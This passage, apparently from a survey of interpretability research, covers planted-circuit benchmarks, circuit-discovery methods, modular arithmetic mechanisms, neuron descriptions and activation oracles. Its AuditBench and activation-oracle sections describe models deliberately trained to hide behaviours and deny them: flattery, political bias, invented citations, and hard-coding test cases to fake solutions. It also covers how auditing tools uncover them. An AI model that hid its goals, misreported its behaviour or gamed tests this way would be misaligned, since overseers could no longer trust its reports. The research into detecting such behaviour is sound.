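Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the models are realistic. For one task, they measured how far the distribution of weights in an MLP block diverged from that of an ordinarily trained network. The divergence was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the InterpBench model. They then ran ACDC on all three kinds of model, replaced the parts it rejected with averages, and recorded how accuracy changed with ACDC's threshold. Over five tasks, the correlation between these accuracy results and those of ordinary networks was 0.57 for Tracr models and 0.80 for InterpBench models.

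These checks establish less than they might seem to. One of them relies on ACDC to certify models that then serve to test ACDC. The ordinary networks in the comparison are also tiny and do only one task each, so the models are realistic by the standard of toy networks. And the models trained without the strictness loss looked slightly more natural, with a correlation of 0.86, although the planted circuit is not the whole truth about them. (Gupta and colleagues consider this difference too small to interpret.)

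### Which method wins

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with four alternatives. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every swap at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output. EAP with integrated gradients averages several such gradients to improve the estimate. The other two are the node and edge versions of subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep.

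The score is AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the true circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. ACDC did significantly better than both kinds of subnetwork probing, though only slightly better than the edge version. It was statistically indistinguishable from EAP with integrated gradients, and plain EAP came last. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection. The way they planted the circuits may therefore explain part of the ranking, since it left little signal for methods that depend on gradients.

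Tan and colleagues reran the methods in 2026 on 15 InterpBench models and one new model, and the ranking changed. With every possible cut-off, the median AUROC was 0.979 for ACDC, 0.975 for EAP with integrated gradients, 0.960 for plain EAP, and 0.855 and 0.848 for the two kinds of subnetwork probing. With ten fixed circuit sizes instead, ACDC's median fell below that of a method that scored 0.887 with every cut-off.

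A method can also have a high AUROC and still return the wrong circuit. In a graph of 262 edges with a true circuit of 15, a method that ranks 15 wrong edges first and the 15 right ones next has an AUROC of 0.94, but its top 15 edges include none of the right ones. The actual results were less extreme. When Tan and colleagues allowed no more edges than the true circuit has, ACDC's circuits had a median precision of 71 per cent and median recall of 56 per cent.

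### What stays matched

InterpBench removes the tidiest features of compiled models, but its planted circuits still assign each step to whole heads and MLP blocks, or to whole layers for indirect object identification. The strictness loss removes any contribution from elsewhere. The planted circuit therefore cannot represent a computation spread thinly over several heads, or one that uses only a few directions within a head. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that heads and layers are a network's natural units, but these models cannot be used to test that doubt because training forces the computation into those units.

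The match is incomplete even within a head, because the discovery methods treat a head's query, key and value as separate nodes, while the training fixes only what the head does as a whole. Gupta and colleagues therefore count the entire head as found if a method finds any of the three. They suggest planting circuits in smaller subspaces as a next step.

Some computations may be hard to fit into the prescribed layout. Tan and colleagues tried to train 30 more models from TracrBench programs, and 21 of them failed to reproduce their program's behaviour. A benchmark made from the models that succeeded favours computations that training can fit into assigned heads and blocks.

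There are also fewer distinct planted circuits than models. Tan and colleagues set aside 48 InterpBench models because each had the same circuit, at the level of heads, as one of eight others. Different programs can compile to the same circuit. Programs that square each number, take its cosine or check whether it is prime all treat one symbol at a time, so the compiler can turn each into a lookup table in a single MLP block. The circuit for all three is then the input, that block and the output. A method that finds this circuit gets a perfect score without identifying which function the block computes.

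The planted circuits are cleaner than the circuit researchers found by hand in GPT-2 Small. In the planted model for indirect object identification, swapping a part inside the circuit changed at least 48 per cent of the outputs and usually nearly all of them, while swapping a part outside it changed at most 0.1 per cent. In GPT-2 Small, swapping a part inside the circuit changed 2.8 per cent of the outputs on average, and swapping a part outside it changed 0.9 per cent. These averages exclude the first MLP block, which has an effect of 99.9 per cent and which the original study did not examine. Some parts outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it, so GPT-2 Small's computation may be more spread out or have more backups than the circuit shows.

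### When the correct circuit fails the test

InterpBench's circuits are known, so researchers can also use them to check the replacement test itself. Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the planted circuit with averages. Of the 14 models that output categories, two kept perfect accuracy, but the worst fell to 63 per cent. Two other models output numbers, which count as correct if they are within 0.05 of the original. Their accuracy fell to 53 per cent and zero.

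An auditor using this test would reject a correct circuit in the last model. Training had swapped parts outside the circuit one at a time, so replacing them all at once may have pushed the network into unfamiliar states. For 69 later models, Gupta and colleagues changed the strictness loss to swap a random half of the outside parts together, which also makes spare parts less likely to act as backups.

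Setting parts to zero also causes trouble, even one part at a time. In a model that compares counts of opening and closing brackets, setting a part outside the circuit to zero typically changed about three quarters of the outputs, whereas swapping it changed almost none. Zeros had given perfect circuits on the Tracr models, so a researcher who chose them for that reason would be badly misled here. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the result might mean their circuits are not entirely correct, though many researchers already consider zeros unreliable.

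### Planted and trained models side by side

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that examine a network's internals, included both kinds of model. They trained one transformer on a planted circuit for indirect object identification, and also ran the methods on four ordinary language models. On those, nobody knows the true circuit, so they measured faithfulness:

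f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the model's preference for the right answer over the alternative, N is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with every part replaced. Mueller and colleagues computed f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the edges, and averaged the gap between f and 1 over that range. The table shows selected results for indirect object identification.

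| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, average gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP with swaps | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact swap of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Swapping every edge separately and measuring the exact effect was the best method on GPT-2 Small but worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. EAP with averages came second on the planted circuit but did much worse on GPT-2 Small.

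Some of this disagreement comes from the measures, because the test on GPT-2 Small uses swaps, which favours methods that also use them. Still, one planted circuit is a poor guide to which method to use on a trained model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later contest based on the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects worked particularly well.

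Half of the range over which the gap is averaged covers circuits that keep more than half of all edges, so a good score is weak evidence about the small circuits that a person could read.

Circuits can reproduce a model's arithmetic almost perfectly even when researchers cannot find the expected algorithm in the model. For two-digit sums and differences in Llama-3.1-8B, the best methods had an average gap of 0.00. Mueller and colleagues then looked in the model for the carry used in the addition method taught at school. If the model stores a carry, moving it from one sum to another should change the answer in a predictable way. The best attempt on Llama changed the answer as predicted in 65 per cent of cases, and results for Gemma-2-2B were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form.

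### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers know much more about small networks trained only on modular addition. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. A circuit made of heads and blocks would include almost all of this network, so the explanation has to come from the numbers that these parts pass to each other.

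The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It then combines the angles of a and b with the formula for the cosine of a sum, and gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)).

This cosine is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. With a single circle, the next-best answer would score 0.998, so the network adds up scores from several circles with different values of w, which widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. A weighted sum of such cosines at five frequencies accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores. Nanda and colleagues also checked the account by removing individual frequencies from the network's activity.

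*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the procedure above the Clock and describes a second one, the Pizza, that similar networks can use. In the Pizza, attention averages the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and their sum is 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8, and their sum is also 4, because 16 wraps around to 4. The MLP block then has to double the midpoint's angle, which takes both 2 and 8 to 4.

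The midpoint is close to the centre when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, and its direction is then hard to read. The Pizza's scores reflect this:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor depends on the difference between a and b, and the Clock's scores have no such factor. Zhong, Liu and colleagues used this contrast to tell the two procedures apart. They found that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights could determine which one it learned, and that some networks ran several procedures in parallel. Both procedures use embeddings, attention, an MLP block and an output, in that order, so a graph of those parts would not distinguish them.

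Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, deliberately created this kind of difference. They wrote six algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and used InterpBench's technique to make 100 variants of each. Their method compares the variants' activations and gives a score near 1 if two sets of variants look alike. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average against each other, while sorting and counting scored 0.01. The result shows that activations can separate algorithms without anyone describing the algorithms first. But the training pushed all variants of one algorithm to hold the same intermediate values, so some of their similarity comes from the training.

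### An integral made of neurons

The description of the Pizza algorithm doesn't explain how an MLP block of ReLU neurons doubles an angle. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains the block as approximating an integral.

Write θ for w(a + b)/2 and r for cos(w(a − b)/2), so that the midpoint is r(cos θ, sin θ). In an idealised version, each neuron has a preferred direction φ, outputs ReLU(r cos(θ − φ)), and contributes to the score of answer c with weight cos(2φ − wc). If there were a neuron for every direction, their total contribution would be

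∫ ReLU(r cos(θ − φ)) cos(2φ − wc) dφ = (2/3) |r| cos(w(a + b − c)),

with φ running once around the circle. Apart from the factor 2/3, this is the Pizza's score. A real block has a limited number of neurons, and each supplies one thin rectangle of the area under the curve. With 16 evenly spaced directions the sum is within 4 per cent of the integral's largest value, and with 32 it is within 1 per cent.

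As with the hourly detectors, accurate labels for the individual neurons would not explain why the block adds correctly, because that depends on how the neurons' directions and output weights fit together. Doubling the number of neurons would double the list of labels, but the formula would stay the same and become more accurate. In the language of circuits, we can label every rectangle but can't say that the rectangles add up to an integral.

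### Heuristics or trigonometry in language models

Two accounts of addition in language models seem to disagree. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traces arithmetic to a sparse set of MLP neurons that each implement a simple rule of thumb. One might fire when the result lies between 150 and 180, another when a number has a particular last digit, and each raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. No single neuron determines the answer, but their combined contributions give the correct answer the highest score. Switching off the neurons whose patterns apply to a given sum makes the model more likely to get it wrong. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both memorisation and a general algorithm.

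Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, find instead that language models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines positions on several circles, with periods such as 10 and 100, and a straight line that tracks the number's size. The models turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b, much as the Clock does. When the researchers replaced activations with points from a fitted helix, the models still answered well, which supports the claim that the models use this structure.

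Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models does not explain why their accounts differ. The accounts largely describe the same process at different levels. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 and has a high threshold fires for a single last digit, since a neighbouring digit reaches only cos 36° = 0.81 of the maximum. A neuron that reads the line fires for all numbers above some size, and one that reads the circle with period 100 fires for a range within each hundred. Nikankin and colleagues found these kinds of pattern, so a helix can look like a bag of heuristics to someone who examines one neuron at a time.

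The helix would also explain why the search for a carry went badly. On a circle with period 100, adding 25 to 17 is one rotation from 17 to 42, and no step records that 7 + 5 is more than ten.

The accounts do conflict about how the model gets from the input numbers to their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark show helices for the two inputs and for the sum, but they did not isolate how the MLP blocks produce the sum's helix. The neurons might fit together systematically, like the rectangles in Yip and colleagues' integral, in which case "heuristics" understates how organized they are. They might also be a patchwork of rules that training assembled for common sums, and a helix may only roughly describe the result. A systematic mechanism should make errors that follow from the geometry, such as confusing neighbouring numbers, whereas a patchwork should fail on sums that few of its rules cover.

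## Explanations in natural language

Natural language seems not to have the limits of circuits, trees and linear scores, since a sentence can state a rule of thumb, a rotation on a circle or an integral, and English can even contain a formula or a program. Very little is impossible to express in it, so misfit mostly occurs when an accurate description exists but is far too long to use. Two readers may also disagree about what a sentence predicts, a problem that decision trees don't have.

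### Describing a neuron and scoring the description

Writing descriptions by hand is impractical for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work by having GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The method has three steps:

1. An explainer model sees passages of text together with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what makes the neuron fire.
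2. A simulator model sees the description and ten passages without their activations, and predicts the activation on each token. Five of the passages are ones on which the neuron fires most strongly, and five are random.
3. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

According to OpenAI's summary of the project, the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Of 307,200 neurons, more than 1,000 had a description that scored at least 0.8. Scores rose when GPT-4 revised its descriptions after thinking of possible counterexamples, and when a larger model wrote the descriptions. EleutherAI, a research group, estimates that describing 1.5 million sparse-autoencoder latents for GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

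A low score may mean that the explainer missed a good short description, that the simulator misread one, or that none exists. OpenAI acknowledges that some neurons may behave in ways too complex to describe briefly, or may represent a concept that people have no word for. The descriptions also cover only what makes a neuron fire, so describing a neuron as firing on full stops doesn't show whether it prepares the model to write a capital letter or counts sentences.

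### Precision, recall and swaps

A high score can be misleading too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about one of the two years. But if one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.05 per cent, so the error will almost never affect the score.

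In their own test, the researchers looked for such errors directly. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it, and the researchers put these in sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large collection of text for strings on which the neuron fired, and checked whether the description covered them. They tested 300 neurons chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. On average, the neuron fired on 64 per cent of the strings that fit its description, and the description covered 50 per cent of the strings on which the neuron fired. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday.

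These figures are bad for descriptions from the top 0.6 per cent, but Huang and colleagues' test is strict in counting any activation above zero as firing. A description that fits only the strong activations therefore misses many weak ones. Weak activations have little influence on the correlation score. Which standard is fairer depends on whether weak activations affect the model's output, and later work on Qwen's neurons by Tigges and colleagues suggests that most hardly do.

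A second test asked whether the described neurons affect the model's answers. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. If a set of neurons represents the year, then giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks of this kind, neurons that Huang and colleagues selected by their GPT-4 descriptions had no more effect than random ones. Neurons they selected because their activity tracked the concept in the test sentences had much more effect, so the layer did contain the information, but the descriptions were a poor guide to where it was. The researchers also found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, so an explanation of one neuron may describe the wrong unit.

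Part of the problem is that English is vague. More than 30 per cent of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron is described as responding to "pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether it should fire on "mozzarella" or "lasagne", and the description can't be wrong about either until someone decides what counts as related. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium. That would remove the vagueness, but a programming language can also fit a network badly, as attempts to translate transformers into RASP showed.

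### Models that answer questions about activations

A newer approach trains a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, call such a model an activation oracle. The user runs the target model on a prompt, records its activations at one layer, and gives them to the oracle along with a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?". The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each recorded activation v. After the oracle's second layer, where the placeholder has an activation h of its own, the method replaces h with

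h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Dividing v by its length puts activations from different layers on the same scale. It also means that two activations pointing in the same direction have the same effect on the oracle, however different their lengths. An oracle of this design therefore can't report anything that the target model stores only in an activation's overall length. (Relative amounts within one activation, as in the onion-like codes of small recurrent networks, survive the rescaling.)

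Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. They then tested the oracles on models that conceal information. In the Taboo task, each of 20 models gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another task, the model secretly follows an encoded instruction in its prompt. The oracle identified the instruction in 59 per cent of cases, against 52 per cent for the best earlier internals-based method. On all four tasks, the best oracles equalled or beat every earlier method based on internals, and on three they equalled or beat every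 other method.

Each of these planted secrets is a word, a user's gender or a short instruction, which is the kind of answer an oracle can give. The tests avoid a common problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text rather than on what the target model computed. Reconstructing the prompt would not reveal the Taboo word, which isn't in the prompt, but it might help with the encoded instruction, which is.

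*Building Better Activation Oracles* also lists hallucination, vagueness and a lack of verifiable faithfulness among the problems of current oracles. Its proposed remedies include better training conversations, using activations from several layers at once, and injecting the activations more strongly. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots for particular concepts, and compares oracles that differ only in whether their training activations came from an ordinary model or one with a Taboo secret. Blind spots are especially awkward here because a language model can produce a fluent answer whether or not it has picked up anything from the activations.

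### Functions that are already sentences

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a planted-truth test for methods that write descriptions. It has more than 2,000 functions, which come with "descriptions of the kind we seek to generate". Two thousand are short programs, half working on numbers and half on strings of letters. The others respond to a concept, such as road transport, or map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital. A language model computes these by following a written instruction, so the planted function is itself an English sentence.

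The method under test can run each function on inputs of its choice. It then writes a description of the function and, for functions on numbers and strings, also a program. To score the description, a separate language model uses it to pick which of three possible results the function produced. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The table shows the percentage scores of a GPT-4-based agent, with and without example inputs to start from.

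| Planted functions | Form of answer | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Program | 33 | – |
| Strings | Program | 23 | – |
| Strings | Sentence | 82 | – |
| Concepts | Sentence | 56 | 89 |
| Relations | Sentence | 78 | 92 |

Schwettmann and colleagues point out that the two scores for strings differ so much because the test of sentences is more forgiving. Suppose that a function changes a word's last letter to the next one in the alphabet and then reverses the word, turning "apple" into "flppa". The description "reverses the word" is wrong, and a program based on it would give "elppa". But the description is good enough to pick "flppa" over "APPLE" and "bpple".

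The best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. Since every function has a short description, these failures don't show that natural language is inadequate. Many occurred because the agent tested uninformative inputs. It tended to try common words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds to arachnids, for example. Giving it a few relevant examples raised its score on concepts from 56 to 89 per cent. The agent also misread its own data. One numerical function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 between about x = 3 and x = 9. The agent measured a value of 8.05 at x = 5, but then wrote that the drop lies between −6 and 0. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes.

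FIND includes some less tidy cases, such as functions with noise or with an exception for one continent, and 15 per cent of the numerical functions are small trained networks. But even those networks learned to imitate a formula from the list. A method could score perfectly on FIND and still be useless for a function that no short program or sentence can describe.

### Behaviours that fit on one line

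In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. Each can be described in one line of text. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it and by training on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour when asked, which gave 56 models in all. The models' accounts of themselves are therefore unreliable by design, as are Pando's unfaithful explanations.

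An investigating agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with each model and then made ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most useful additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It has the model continue a wide variety of raw texts outside the usual chat format, and doesn't look inside the model.

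Tools that use the model's internals did less well. Activation oracles were among the best of them and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. They were very helpful in some cases. For one model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 1 with chat alone. But on the models trained more strongly against confession, the agent did slightly worse on average with tools based on internals than without them.

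How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered more than which tool the agent had. On models trained on documents, the text-continuation tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the agent worse. Sheshadri and colleagues note that continuing text resembles the format of the training documents. Those documents also state the hidden behaviour in English, so a tool that gets the model to write freely can recover a sentence from the model's training data. The models that learned from demonstrations had no such sentence to repeat, and are probably the better guide to behaviour that arises by accident.

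Even when a tool found the right evidence, the agent often failed to reach the right explanation. One model writes fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found latents about the format of inputs and outputs in programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Another model becomes increasingly cheerful during a conversation. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. A more capable investigator might well do better in both cases.

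Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges more diffusely. A real model might treat some users unfairly through hundreds of small tendencies that add up, without any rule that a person could state in a line. Neither FIND nor AuditBench includes such a case, and their scoring methods would not suit one. AuditBench scores a guess only on whether it captures the planted behaviour, so it doesn't measure how much a roughly correct sentence leaves out. It also counts an accurate sentence about some other oddity of the model as a miss.

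There are far more possible functions than short sentences to describe them. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000²⁰, or about 2²⁶⁶, strings of 20 words, most of them nonsense. There are 2⁵¹² functions from just nine on-off inputs to one on-off output, so almost none of them can have its own 20-word sentence. A benchmark made of behaviours that can be described in one line therefore samples a tiny part of what a network could do, and a part that is unusually easy to describe. The calculation doesn't show that the behaviour of trained networks is hard to describe, because they are not random functions.

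### The case for new words

FIND and AuditBench plant concepts that people already have words for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that trained models have many other concepts, and that researchers will need new words for them. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. People and models divide up the world differently. Even where they seem to share a concept, such as sentiment, a careful look would probably reveal differences.
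2. Understanding and controlling a model are problems of communication, because people have to refer to the model's concepts and convey their own.
3. Communication needs concise words. A long description is tiresome to repeat and hard to combine with other words, in the way that "house" combines into "houseboat" and "courthouse".
4. Existing words refer to human concepts. Using them for a model's concepts encourages researchers to find what they expect, as when OpenAI named one unit a "sentiment neuron".
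5. People therefore need new words, both for the model's concepts and for making their own precise to the model.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume that machines and humans use different concepts. Their main example is a move that surprised human experts, the 37th in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They expect the gap to widen as machines overtake people, but superhuman performance doesn't by itself imply unfamiliar concepts. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, and a chess program could win by looking further ahead using familiar concepts.

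The paper's title is also stronger than its argument. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a description in existing words may be possible for any concept, "albeit a potentially long and cumbersome one", so their claim is about the length of explanations. A new word shortens every later explanation that uses it, but people have to learn what it means, and it saves effort overall only if they use it often enough. The researchers make a similar point when they say that words with too exact a meaning fall out of use. They also accept that having a word for a concept is not the same as understanding it.

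### Teaching a model a new word

Their proof of concept adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and training adjusts only the new word's embedding until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of response. Prompts without the new word give the same results as before.

One new word stood for variety. When the researchers asked Google's model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a randomly chosen target. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more. Another new word made the model keep to a requested length far more often. Both words convey to the model human concepts that English already has words for.

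A third word went in the other direction. The researchers trained it on pairs of Gemma's own responses, one that Gemma had rated highly and one that it had rated poorly, so the word stands for whatever Gemma treats as good. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely" good in this sense. When asked for the opposite, it refused, saying that it could not provide unsafe recipes. Gemma rated responses of the first kind 3.8 out of 5 on average, and responses of the second kind 3.2. This is a small discovery about the model, and existing words were enough to report it.

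In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then asked a model to explain its new words. They trained seven words in a small version of Gemma, each on examples of one kind of response, and asked the model questions such as what a response of that kind is like. Another model condensed the answers into a description. To test a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the gap between the model's default behaviour and the training examples it closed. They also tested single-word synonyms that the model suggested. The table shows the percentage of the gap closed for five of the concepts, and the average for all seven.

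| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Average of all seven | 92 | 83 | 39 |

On average, a paragraph of ordinary English did nearly as well as the new word, while a single existing word did much worse. This fits the view that existing vocabulary is adequate but long-winded. But the test favours existing vocabulary, because the researchers produced the training examples by giving a strong model instructions in English, so all seven concepts had a short English description from the start. The failure on "like" is therefore informative, because "use the word 'like' a lot" would have been a perfect answer and the model did not produce it.

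A description can also score highly without being right. The description for wrong answers tells the model to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with a single random word. It produces wrong answers and scores 127 per cent, but it would give readers a poor idea of the training examples. The test measures whether a description has the right effect on the model, which is a form of behavioural faithfulness.

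Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that stands for single-sentence answers. The researchers thought this was a mistake until they tried it. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They are good evidence that the same word can have different meanings for people and models. They also raise a doubt about automatic scoring. When one language model writes a description and another tests it, the description may pass because the two models share a meaning that a human reader would miss.

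Only one of the experiments used a concept without a convenient name. The researchers trained a word for responses that Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference response. With the new word, the model produced such responses 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when it was given five examples in its prompt instead. The argument for new words is strongest in cases like this, but the result concerns control and doesn't explain what makes those responses more probable. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of both projects, says that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned in this way. Later work has also used new words mainly for control. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) teaches a model a word for an unwanted trait, uses the word as the system prompt during further training, and removes that prompt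 before deployment.

### Can people understand everything a network learns?

New words help only if people can learn what they mean. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a model's computation but that people could not understand with any amount of effort or translation. They conjecture that such concepts are rare or absent, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class", and the weak form is that they can understand most of it.

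Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true. They present it as an assumption that interpretability research needs, and call on others to make it precise and to prove or refute it. It can't be refuted at present because they leave the complexity class undefined, so a defender who met an incomprehensible model could always place that model in a higher class. They compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. This comparison gives only limited support, because the principle requires concise explanations to exist, and the ability to simulate doesn't provide them. A person with enough paper and time could carry out a network's multiplications by hand without understanding the network any better.

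The principle is mostly compatible with the case for new words. It allows people to use time, tools and unfamiliar concepts, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also believe that people can learn many of a model's concepts. The main disagreement is with anyone who thinks that today's vocabulary is enough, or that people will never understand some of what networks learn.

The best evidence on both questions comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrate the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. According to Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, each of the four had won a world championship title of some kind. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that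 people lack but can grasp.

If that is right, it supports both explanatory optimism and the premise that machines have concepts people lack. The support for optimism is limited, though, because the researchers looked for concepts that were teachable as well as new. Their success doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The pupils were also among the best players in the world, and almost everyone else may be unable to learn the same concepts.

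The study also does not show that new words are necessary, because the grandmasters learned from positions on a board. Well-chosen examples can convey a concept that has no name and no short definition. But a player who solves more positions after such training may still be unable to state the concept, and an auditor would need to state it to justify a decision about a model.

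## Richer languages and controls for misfit

When a language cannot express what a network computes, researchers can use a more expressive language, or keep the language and choose different variables. Choosing different variables resolved a puzzle about a small transformer that predicts moves in the game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps.

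### Black and white, or mine and theirs

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, such as "A4", but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To test whether it tracks the board, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict from an activation whether each square is empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer of the network, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7 per cent at the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not linearly.

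Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same network with different labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" otherwise. Linear probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly with these labels, and about 75 per cent with black and white labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same gap for a separately trained network.

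A little algebra explains the gap. Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of a disc is then

c = m × t,

where 1 means black and −1 means white. This is XOR, written with 1 and −1 instead of on and off, and no linear function of m and t approximates it. A linear probe can still tell which squares are empty, but it mostly has to guess the colours of the others. About 53 per cent of squares were empty in Li and colleagues' data, so perfect knowledge of the empty squares plus a coin flip for the rest would score 76.5 per cent. The black-and-white linear probes scored between 75 and 80 per cent. A probe with a hidden layer does better because it can carry out the multiplication itself.

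Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses these directions. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' more complicated edit, which adjusts the activations step by step until a non-linear probe reports the new board, averaged 0.12 errors.

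The original finding was correct about the variable "black" but misleading about the network. A richer language was unnecessary once someone had thought of the right variables. For most networks, nobody has thought of them yet, so researchers have tried to learn automatically how to translate activations into variables.

### Swapping a variable between two runs

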